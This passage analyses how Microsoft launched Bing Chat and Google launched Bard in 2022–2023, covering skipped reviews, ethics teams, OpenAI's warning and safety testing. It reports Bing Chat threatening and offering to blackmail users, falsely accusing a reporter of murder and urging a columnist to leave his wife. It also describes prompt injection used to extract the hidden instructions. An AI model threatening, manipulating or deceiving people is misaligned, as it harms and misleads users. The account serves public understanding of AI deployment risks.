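Gupta complained on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Gupta was using the early GPT-4, as the evidence suggests, Microsoft had already skipped the board's review by then, and panic over ChatGPT's success cannot have been the reason. That would contradict the common account that Google and Microsoft were careful until ChatGPT's success frightened them into taking shortcuts. If Gupta was using an older model, the unapproved test could have started in December, after ChatGPT's release.

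Microsoft had reasons to hurry even without ChatGPT. Its managers had seen a way to win customers from Google when OpenAI gave them a demonstration in the summer, and in Arrow's terms Microsoft was close to being the newcomer in search. Such a company may cut corners because it sees an opportunity, even when no rival threatens it.

The lapse may also have happened because the staff in charge saw GPT-4 as an upgrade to an existing experiment, since Sydney had been running in India for about two years, and not as a first release that needed the board's approval. No public evidence confirms or rules this out. If they did see it that way, Microsoft's wealth was irrelevant, because the company could easily have paid for the review but nobody made sure it took place.

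ChatGPT may still have influenced what Microsoft did next. The Indian test reached a limited number of people, but in February 2023 the company presented its chatbot to the whole world. By then Microsoft's managers had seen how many people wanted to use a chatbot, and they knew Google had seen it too. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* describes a warning that OpenAI gave Microsoft before the launch.

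## Microsoft launches Bing Chat, February 2023

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without training it further. Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February anyway. Ten days later, after the chatbot had threatened users and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his marriage, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

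### From the first demonstration to the waiting list

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, traces the project to the summer of 2022, when he first tried OpenAI's new model. He told Nilay Patel of The Verge in *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search* that he asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu, and that the result persuaded him the model would change search. He then pushed every product team to adopt the technology, according to the New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted.

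Microsoft's staff began testing GPT-4 in late summer, and by November an early version was probably answering users in the Indian trial. So the company had been working on its chatbot for months when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of the release, the Journal reported, and some employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

Microsoft presented Bing Chat at its headquarters on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) called the release a limited preview. Anyone could try a few sample questions but had to join a waiting list to ask their own. Users needed a Microsoft account, and children's accounts were not eligible.

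The preview was small only for a company with more than a billion users. Microsoft said on the first day that it would expand the preview to millions of people within weeks. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, the company said it was already testing with selected people in more than 169 countries. Nadella would not tell Patel whether the model was GPT-4. It was, and Microsoft's customers were using it a month before OpenAI released GPT-4 under that name.

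### How Bing Chat combined a language model with a search engine

GPT-4's training text ended at a certain date, so on its own the model had no information about later events. Microsoft addressed this with its Prometheus system, which Jordi Ribas explained in *Building the New Bing*.

One of the sample questions in the launch post was whether an Ikea Klippan sofa would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. To answer it, the system needs the measurements of both the sofa and the car. A component called the Bing Orchestrator writes search queries, runs them through Bing and can then write more. The system then gives the language model the user's question, the recent conversation, the top search results and a set of hidden instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt. The model uses these to write a reply, and the system adds links to the sources.

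Microsoft called this method grounding. A statement is grounded if the search results or other material given to the model support it. But grounding doesn't force the model to use only that material, because it still writes by predicting likely words. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the product's safety measures, acknowledges that replies could contain information that wasn't in any of the sources. The company's early evaluations suggested that this happened more often with calculations, company earnings, share prices and exact dates.

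Ribas also said the Bing team disagreed about the design. Some wanted to add a generated answer to the ordinary results page, while others wanted people to search by having a conversation. Microsoft combined the two. The disagreement seems to have been about convenience, but the choice also affected safety, because users can't have a two-hour conversation with a single answer on a results page.

### A small share of a very profitable market

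Microsoft's managers had worried about Google's lead in AI for years. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, the company's co-founder. The email later became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The heavily redacted exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), shows that Scott had at first dismissed AI laboratories' game-playing programs as stunts. He changed his mind when Microsoft tried to copy BERT, a Google language model.

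Microsoft knew BERT's design but needed about six months to train a version with 340 million parameters, because its computing systems were not good enough. Google had the model at least six months before Microsoft began, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and start on something larger. Scott was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

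Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and called it a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI that year. Nadella's wording suggests that he had already made up his mind, although Confino (2024), writing in Fortune, credits this exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

By February 2023 Microsoft's managers were talking about search very differently. On the afternoon of the launch, Hood and Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows and search, explained it to investors in Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Advertisers had spent more than $500bn online in 2022, about 40% of it on search, so each percentage point of the search market was worth about $2bn a year. A gain of ten points would have increased Microsoft's revenue of $198bn by about a tenth. Hood called the company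 "a very small share player" with plenty of room to grow.

The new Bing would cost more to run because generating an answer with a language model is more expensive than listing links. Nadella saw the higher cost as an advantage. According to the brokerage news service Moomoo, he told the Financial Times that the gross margin on search, the share of revenue left after direct costs, would now fall forever. Google handled about thirty times as many searches as Bing, so if chat added the same amount to the cost of each search, Google's extra bill would be about thirty times Microsoft's.

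Nadella told Patel that in this race Microsoft gained from every new user, while "someone else has to play to protect it all". He called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search and said he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he added. In Fortt Knox's interview *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, he said he had never felt so "liberated in terms of opportunity".

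Microsoft was attacking Google's search business and had little to defend, since search brought in only a small part of its own revenue. Scott's email shows an older, defensive motive, because a cloud company that couldn't train large models might eventually lose customers. But Microsoft had largely dealt with that danger by investing in OpenAI and building computers for it. If Microsoft had delayed Bing Chat by three months, it would probably have lost the chance to be first, but almost none of its existing revenue.

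This makes Microsoft's launch harder to reconcile than Google's with the belief that wealth makes companies cautious. Google's managers could argue that waiting endangered most of the company's income, but Microsoft faced no comparable danger and could easily have afforded a delay. Its small share of the search market may even have made its managers bolder. Hood told investors that being a smaller player let the company experiment and release features quickly. Patel asked Nadella whether it also let Microsoft take legal and regulatory risks that Google could not, and Nadella replied that he didn't look at it that way.

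### Warnings from ethics staff and OpenAI

Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society, according to the Times. Testing before a launch could not have shown whether these predictions were right, because they concerned society over many years.

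Some of the ethics experts working on the chatbot also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for it because the chatbot sometimes gave false details. In response, Microsoft grounded its replies in search results, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Five current and former employees told the Times Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own AI guidelines. Three people said the ethics experts could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to train its systems, although transparency was one of Microsoft's principles. Natasha Crampton, who ran the company's Office of Responsible AI, replied that key people had access to the data and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

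Microsoft was also breaking up one of its largest ethics teams, Ethics and Society, which helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

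Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the change. Montgomery said Scott and Nadella were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company's products had already done to society. Montgomery declined, saying the pressure would stay the same. He said the team was evolving and would not disappear.

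The recording is unusually good evidence because it records what a manager told staff at the time, before there was a failed launch to explain. It also shows that the pressure existed in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so the later rivalry with Google cannot have started it, though it may have increased it.

The same team had already raised concerns about Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. It found that a prompt naming an artist and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work, and proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft released the tool in a few countries that October without doing so. Microsoft said it had changed the product to address the team's concerns.

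The best-known warning came from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises the Journal's June 2023 report. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly and described the risks of using an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training. OpenAI said reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time.

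If the report is right, Microsoft cut corners by overruling OpenAI, which knew the model better than anyone and gave specific reasons for its warning. But the Journal's sources are anonymous, and other outlets repeated its story without independently confirming it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a slower Bing launch, because its own chatbot competed for some of the same users. The warning is still believable, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers and had reason not to annoy it, and because the warning matches what went wrong.

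### Errors, threats and a declaration of love

Journalists and users found that the chatbot had made up information in several answers in Microsoft's own demonstrations, including when it summarised financial reports. Microsoft's launch post had suggested that customers could ask the chatbot to summarise a long financial report, compare it with a competitor's results and put the comparison in a table. By April Microsoft was listing company earnings among the subjects on which the chatbot was less reliable, but it did not say whether it had known this in February.

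On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. In prompt injection, a user writes a message that causes the model to disregard its developer's instructions. The hidden instructions referred to the chatbot as Sydney and included a rule against disclosing that name. Marvin von Hagen did the same the next day and posted the results on Twitter. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

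Five days later von Hagen asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his posts and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that "my rules are more important than not harming you". Web search made Bing Chat better informed, but also gave it material for threats against a named person. Without web access, it could not have produced this reply unless von Hagen had told it about the posts himself.

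The chatbot also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail and ruin him, and falsely accused an Associated Press reporter of committing a murder in the 1990s. When one user asked about showings of the second *Avatar* film, it gave a wrong answer and insisted that the year was still 2022. It told an editor at The Verge a made-up story about spying on one of its developers, falling in love with the person and then committing murder.

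Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for about two hours. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be human and had destructive wishes. It then said it loved Roose, claimed he didn't love his wife and urged him to leave her. Roose published the conversation on 16 February and wrote that it had disturbed him so much that he could not sleep, according to GeekWire.

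Bing Chat could search and write, but it could not carry out its threats. Most of the known damage was to Microsoft's reputation. But the company had released a product that insulted and frightened some of its first users, much as the Sydney chatbot had done in India less than three months earlier.

Microsoft responded on 17 February with another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, which announced a limit of five turns per conversation and fifty a day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new conversation, and the system cleared the old one from the model's input. Microsoft also changed the chatbot's instructions so that it would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and refuse to discuss whether it was sentient.

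Many users complained that the limits made the chatbot useless. Within days Microsoft raised them to six turns a conversation and sixty a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It later allowed thirty turns a conversation.

### Why the chatbot behaved this way

Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying the problems tended to appear after 15 or more questions, when the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that "are not necessarily helpful". Ribas wrote that very long chats could "confuse" the model, but did not explain how.

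The design suggests a likely mechanism, though Microsoft has not confirmed it. For each reply, the model predicted what should come next from the recent conversation. After an hour of talk about secret wishes, a strange confession is a more likely continuation than an ordinary search answer. The confession then becomes part of the input for the next reply and makes another one more likely. Clearing the conversation after five turns would break this cycle. But conversation length does not explain every case. The chatbot's threat to von Hagen was apparently a reply to a simple question about himself, and its hostile material came from a web search.

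Some outside commentators speculated that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used on ChatGPT. The Journal reported that OpenAI wanted the model to have more training, which is consistent with this, but didn't specify what kind. Nadella told Patel on launch day that Microsoft was using human judgement to train the model "to be aligned with human feedback". It therefore seems more likely that Microsoft did too little of this training than that it did none.

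Another conjecture is that the model had learned the Sydney character in training, so new instructions could hide the character but not remove it. This fits the fact that some users brought Sydney back with special prompts after Microsoft's changes, although a capable language model can imitate almost any character that a user describes well enough.

The false statements probably had a more ordinary cause. Willison quotes Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin, who argued that hallucination and creativity were the same thing. He said engineers could suppress it, but then the chatbot would answer "I don't know" all the time or just repeat search results, which might also be wrong. Parakhin conceded that the chatbot should sound less confident. On this account, Microsoft accepted some false answers in exchange for a livelier product. Bing Chat may have had all of the problems that these explanations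 describe.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft gave its fullest reply in the April paper on safety measures. The company began exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022, before adding any safeguards of its own, and worked with OpenAI to provoke harmful answers and find ways to misuse the model. OpenAI used the lessons to develop the model further, and Microsoft used them to develop its first safeguards. Before the preview, a multidisciplinary team attacked the chatbot itself in many rounds. Other testers used it normally and looked for faults.

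Microsoft also tried to measure how often the chatbot produced harmful content. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and a second AI program played the user in simulated conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the harmful ones, following guidelines that staff had revised until its labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft repeated the measurement whenever it changed the product. In a conversation published by Microsoft, the researcher who led the work on harmful content recalled feeling "anxious but excited". The researcher's team had spent the previous eight months developing ways to measure unfair treatment by AI systems.

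Bing Chat had several layers of protection. Programs called classifiers checked searches, messages and replies for harmful content. If they found any, the system could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. The hidden instructions guided the model's behaviour, and the links let readers check its claims. Microsoft said it restricted the preview to find problems before a wider release, and that it was changing the product every day. Ribas wrote that the team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab.

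Microsoft tested the chatbot substantially before releasing it, but simulated conversations can measure only the kinds of harm that the people writing the templates have thought of. They probably did not anticipate that the chatbot would declare love for a columnist.

Microsoft's experience with an earlier chatbot may have led it to focus on hate speech. In 2016 it had released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. Sarah Bird, a leader of the company's responsible AI work, told Calcalist that Tay had been "a very important learning experience". Bing Chat did not repeat Tay's failure on nearly the same scale, and its hate speech filters probably helped. But most of its notorious replies were manipulative or menacing and contained no slurs, and manipulation is harder for a classifier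 to detect than a racist insult.

Microsoft corrected the fault quickly, adding the five-turn limit the day after Roose's column appeared. But the limit was simple enough to include from the start, and it would have inconvenienced few people, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Those figures came from the preview, so the company could not have known them exactly beforehand. It had other reasons to start cautiously, though, including OpenAI's reported warning and the Indian complaint. Launching with short conversations and lengthening them as the model improved would have cost the company almost nothing and would not have delayed the launch.

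### The ethics team and the race after the launch

After the launch, the remaining members of Ethics and Society together listed their remaining concerns, including that users might come to depend on the chatbot, believe its inaccurate answers or mistake it for a person because it called itself "I" and used emojis. Montgomery had assured them in December that their work was vital. On 6 March 2023, he told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of a wider cut of 10,000 jobs.

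Saving money can hardly have been the main reason. If each of the seven cost Microsoft half a million dollars a year, the company earned enough operating profit to cover the annual total in about 22 minutes. Crampton later gave a different reason, saying that "a single team or a single discipline" could not meet the company's aims, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. She told the Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, and Microsoft said it had increased the number over six years.

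Spreading specialists among product teams can be sensible because they see decisions earlier, but it also makes them answer to managers whose job is to release the product. Former members of the team told Platformer that designers often did not know how to apply the central office's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them.

In an internal email that same month, obtained by the Times, Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Schillace wrote this after Bing Chat's release, so the email shows how at least one senior person thought after seeing the launch go wrong, but not why Microsoft decided to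 launch. His view is consistent with what Montgomery had said five months earlier.

Being first brought Bing some new users. In March, Microsoft said that Bing had 100 million daily users and that a third of them were new since the relaunch. But in October, Nadella told a court that even ChatGPT's technology had not helped Bing's market share (Naishadham, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*). A lead of a few weeks had not been enough to gain share in search, but Nadella blamed unfair tactics by Google, so the result does not prove that Schillace was wrong about other markets.

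## Google declares a code red and releases Bard, December 2022 to March 2023

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had kept its earlier chatbots private for three years. During those 111 days, Google's executives sped up product reviews and accepted more risk. Two reviewers reportedly advised the company to block the release, and the head of their team changed their report before senior managers approved the launch.

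### The emergency order

In December 2022 Google's managers declared a code red, an emergency order to prioritize the response to ChatGPT. Grant and Metz reported it in The New York Times that month, drawing on a memo and an audio recording. Sundar Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and redirected many groups. Google reassigned employees from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before its conference in May 2023.

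Moving Trust and Safety staff could have weakened Google's safeguards, because their usual job is to keep abuse and harmful content out of its products. But Grant and Metz do not say how many moved, and some may have kept looking for harm after they moved.

With Google's search advertising at risk, one executive described the new work as make or break for the company's future, Grant and Metz reported.

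Accounts differ on who declared the code red. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Pichai had declared it, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Pichai denied this at the end of March on the Hard Fork podcast episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), but said others had probably sent emails announcing a code red. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) then attributed the order to "someone in management".

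Whoever used the phrase "code red," Pichai confirmed in the same interview that he was asking teams to move with urgency. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, said he understood that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting a goal related to AI. If that is right, an employee who argued for delay might have put a colleague's pay at risk.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, also took part. In December they met executives several times, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search, according to two unnamed people quoted in the January report. Pichai confirmed that he had called them and that they had held a few meetings.

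### Faster reviews and more risk

The Times learned from an internal slide presentation that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel of senior executives that considered sensitive launches, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its members included Jeff Dean, the head of AI, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. The council reviewed products planned for May, including an image generator and a new version of AI Test Kitchen, the app with a few narrow LaMDA demos. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

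At a council meeting after ChatGPT's release, perhaps the same one, Walker told the executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track AI projects. This account is second-hand and comes from a recording, reviewed by the Times, in which Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation team, described the meeting to her staff. According to Communications Today, she recalled Walker saying, "This is the company priority," asking for the executives' concerns and adding, "Let's get in line." Gennai also said that some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

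The slide presentation described a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to review their own work, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

On *Hard Fork*, Pichai defended the Green Lane as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company, and said Google's commitment to safety was unwavering. A review can be faster without being less thorough. If a review takes two weeks of work but waits six weeks in a queue, for example, a fast lane could cut the total from eight weeks to two.

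One of Google's harshest critics unintentionally supports this defence in part. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous former senior employee who said that staff submitted products for review through an online form that sent no alerts, and that reviewers usually had no deadline. A request could wait a long time for someone who was out of the office. But Google could remove such delays without having teams judge their own products or accepting more risk, and Pichai's explanation does not account for either change.

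The presentation also listed getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation as priorities for the planned demonstration of chatbot search. It set a lower standard for other products, where Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false content rather than prevent it, through measures such as blocking certain words.

Google's own analysis had already found that its tools identified hateful, toxic, sexual and violent material less accurately than both OpenAI's tools and people. OpenAI's figures were self-reported, so the gap between the two companies' tools may have been smaller than it looked, but this doesn't affect the comparison with people.

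Gennai told the Responsible Innovation team about the new priorities at a December meeting. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release, and engineers still had to reach 100% in some, such as child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to the Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal.

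Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, so a fairness score of 80% does not necessarily mean that one answer in five was biased. Gennai's reason for the compromise was the pace of releases, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Google had found bias to be less harmful than it used to think. There is still a case for treating the categories differently, because no developer could remove all bias from a language model and a company with limited time should deal with the gravest harms first.

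Alphabet's job cuts in January removed at least three people from its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programmes. Google said it was continuing to invest in this work. Three salaries were trivial for a company with Alphabet's cash, so a shortage of money cannot explain why it cut these specialists in particular. Current and former workers told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to obstruct the new AI tools or try to kill them off.

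### A hundred days and a mistake about a telescope

Wired later reported that Google drafted about 100 employees and gave them 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. They could start from LaMDA, a model Google had been developing for years, so they mostly had to turn it into a product.

At the start of February, Pichai told investors that the public would be able to use Google's latest language models "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). On 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented Bing Chat, he announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). "Trusted testers" would use it first, and the public would get access in the coming weeks. He promised that Google would combine the testers' comments with internal testing until Bard's answers met a high standard for quality, safety and factual support.

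Google advertised Bard with a short animation on Twitter. In it, a user asked which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. But a European telescope in Chile had taken such pictures in 2004, as Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters on 8 February in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

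Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100bn in market value. That was a third more than its operating profit for all of 2022, although shareholders bore the loss and the business itself lost no cash.

The error was probably not the only cause. At an event in Paris that morning, Google had given no details of how or when it would add Bard to its search engine, while Microsoft had shown a working product the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google seemed to have neglected to use AI in search and then rushed to catch up, which led to the wrong answer. Investors may therefore have been punishing Google for slowness as well as carelessness, and a manager watching the share price could have concluded that the company should hurry even more. On the day Google released Bard, the shares had risen almost 4% by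 the afternoon, though other news may have contributed.

Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with the trusted testers. Google had therefore advertised Bard before outside testing had properly begun. The advertisement had more than a million views by the time Reuters published its story. Anyone who checked the answer with a simple web search would probably have found the error.

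### What 80,000 employees found

In mid-February Pichai asked Google's staff to spend two to four hours each on Bard, according to CMSWire. Google asked them to "pressure test" the chatbot and rewrite its bad answers. In a memo on the day of the release, Pichai thanked 80,000 employees for taking part and mentioned 10,000 trusted testers from a variety of backgrounds, according to a CNBC report reproduced by Newsio (2023).

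If all 80,000 employees spent the time Pichai had asked for, they put in a total of 160,000 to 320,000 hours, equal to 80 to 160 years of full-time work for one person. Few other companies could have tested a product on this scale in five weeks, so Google's size did allow some caution.

However, LaMDA's testers had mostly missed rare faults, and adding testers helps find such faults only if they try unusual things. Testing also makes a product safer only if the company acts on the results before release.

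Employees often criticized Bard harshly in comments, some of which Bloomberg saw in screenshots. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". An employee who repeatedly asked Bard how to land a plane reported that its advice would often have caused a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. In February an employee asked the company not to launch Bard, in a message that began "Bard is worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

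The answers about flying and diving are the most serious of these faults because following them could kill someone. In its report, Bloomberg doesn't say whether Google corrected them before the release or how often Bard gave dangerous advice. Employees who had been asked to look for weaknesses were likely to report the worst answers they found.

Staff raised doubts about Bard at a company meeting on 2 March. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, relays a CNBC account based on audio of the meeting. One employee asked why search should be the first big use for a program that sounded human but was bad at keeping to the facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, answered that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like a search engine. When another employee called the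 launch a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy, Pichai disagreed and said Google had been working on AI for a long time.

Krawczyk's distinction mattered for safety because made-up details are useful in a story but harmful in an answer about diving. But his admission shows that Google expected some people to ask Bard factual questions however the company described it.

### The disputed risk evaluation

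In March, two members of the Responsible Innovation team submitted their evaluation of Bard's risks. Gennai changed the document before it went to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. The Times and Bloomberg reported on the evaluation in April, and Gennai replied to both.

| Point | Evidence | Gennai's account |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers advised Google to block the release | Two anonymous people, quoted by the Times | Reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead |
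| Gennai took out this advice | The same two people | No direct denial in her published replies |
| Gennai made the risks look less severe | The same two people | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks |
| Gennai overruled the evaluation | Anonymous people, quoted by Bloomberg | The decision was not solely hers |
| Senior leaders approved a limited launch | Gennai's own statement | They required more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers |

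Gennai's replies make it more likely that the reviewers advised against the release, because her explanation that they weren't supposed to give an opinion on the launch makes most sense if they had given one. Both accounts of her edits may be partly true, since she could have deleted the recommendation and added new risks to the list. The accounts conflict mainly over whether she made the risks look less serious. Comparing the document before and after her edits could settle that, but neither newspaper published the two versions.

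It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to block Bard. Gennai said she had "escalated the resulting analysis", which suggests that the leaders received her edited version. They either approved the launch without knowing about the original advice or knowingly overruled their own specialists.

Gennai's defence relies heavily on the word "experiment". Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Gennai said the label also limited what her reviewers could say. Before ChatGPT, Google's reviewers decided whether a project should go ahead, and executives refused even a limited release of Meena. Now the company could offer a chatbot to the public in two countries without asking its reviewers whether to release it.

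Gennai may not have broken any rule. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were voluntary, and Gennai later said that the usual review steps did not apply to a preview. But if the two anonymous sources are right, Google still cut corners with Bard by setting aside the advice of people whose job was to judge its risks.

The former employee quoted by Fox Business repeated the accusation in 2024 and crudely dismissed Gennai's explanation. This person said that some staff wanted to examine the data behind Bard after seeing worrying results, but that managers refused because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google replied that the claims were old, reflected one former employee's view, and misrepresented how it launched products.

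This is weak evidence because it comes from a single anonymous person, who may have been one of the Times's original sources, so it does not independently confirm the first reports. The same person said that many employees who did reviews had no technical or AI background. If that applied to the two who assessed Bard, Gennai might have had good reason to correct their assumptions, but nobody has publicly identified the two reviewers.

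Google later moved the Responsible Innovation team into compliance and safety departments under Walker, the executive who had told the council to fast-track AI projects. The former employee said risk assessments then focused less on possible harm to users and more on risks to Google's business. Google (2026) says it now reviews its most advanced models and the products that use them separately before launch, and that experts review risks centrally.

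### The caution that remained

Google released Bard with more restrictions than Microsoft had placed on Bing Chat six weeks earlier. Google's launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), describes most of them. Computing's *Google starts rolling out Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* adds the limits on age and language.

| Restriction | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Access | Adults in the United States and Britain could join a waiting list |
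| Language | Bard worked only in English |
| Model | Google used a small version of LaMDA |
| Conversation length | Google capped the number of exchanges from the first day |
| Warnings | A notice said that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right |
| Checking | Users often saw several drafts, and a "Google it" button suggested searches |

The limit on conversation length was probably the most useful of these. Bing Chat had behaved worst in long conversations, and Microsoft had capped their length only after the chatbot threatened people. Hsiao and Collins said Google's cap was meant to keep conversations helpful and on topic. Whether or not Google copied the idea, it had several weeks before its own launch to watch what went wrong at Microsoft.

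Pichai gave different reasons for the small model at different times. In February he wrote that it needed much less computing power, so more people could use Bard and give feedback. On *Hard Fork* he said Google had been careful not to release a more capable model until the company was sure it could handle it. He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. The Decoder pointed out that small models are cheaper to run, which matters to a company that might receive hundreds of millions of queries a day.

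The reasons are compatible, but they make the small model weak evidence that Google was being cautious. A weaker model may be less useful to someone who wants to do harm, but it also tends to contain less information and get more facts wrong. The restraint was also brief. Nine days after the release, Pichai said Google would soon move Bard to one of its more capable models, perhaps by the time the interview came out.

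Google was more candid about errors than it had been in February. The launch post included a sample answer in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong, and Hsiao and Collins gave the correct one. Pichai warned staff in a memo that day that "things will go wrong". In April he told an interviewer that nobody in the field had solved hallucination and that people disagreed intensely over whether anyone could (Fortune, 2023).

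In SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed from its ethical AI team in 2021, called the "experiment" label "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability. Krawczyk replied to such doubts by saying the "Google it" button helped make up for the technology's limitations.

A warning helps users who read it, and the waiting list restricted who could use Bard at first, but neither changed the answers Bard gave. The button also suited Google's business, because it sent people from the chatbot back to the search pages where the company earned most of its money.

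Fortune (2023) gave a commercial reason for the careful release. Billions of people relied on Google's search engine, so a badly behaved chatbot could damage its image and advertising sales more than it would hurt a rival. Askell and colleagues would expect this caution from an established firm with a valuable reputation. The same concern may explain why Google kept so many small restrictions even as it weakened the review that could have stopped the launch.

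### Employees who wanted to move faster

Some Google employees thought that the company had done enough safety work and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Like most of Bard's critics, they spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and Bloomberg's report includes no measurements to support their view. An early test was at least consistent with it. When the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) asked Bard for biographies of two of its writers, Bard answered that it did not have enough information, whereas ChatGPT had invented several facts about one of them. Bard's refusal misled nobody, but it was less helpful, since the web contained plenty of material on both writers.

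Others thought Google had been too cautious for years. A former employee told Bloomberg that, before the code red, engineers could struggle to get access to the company's most advanced models. They often tested ideas on other companies' models before trying to get through Google's bureaucracy. Some staff argued for releasing new technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager on Meena, saw "some positive changes" in the code red.

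These employees had identified a real problem with the old system. Keeping a model from the company's own engineers does little to protect the public, and it may stop the engineers from finding faults. But Google could have given its staff access to the models without releasing them to the public sooner.

### The harm that Bard did

The published investigations do not identify anyone whom Bard injured. Employees received the dangerous advice about flying and diving while testing the chatbot before its release. After the release, reporters found ordinary errors and some answers that embarrassed Google. On the first day, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked Bard which side it took in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Bard answered that it sided with the government and hoped the court would break up Google's monopoly (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said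 the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Google replied that Bard could reflect opinions in its training material and should not endorse a view on subjective questions.

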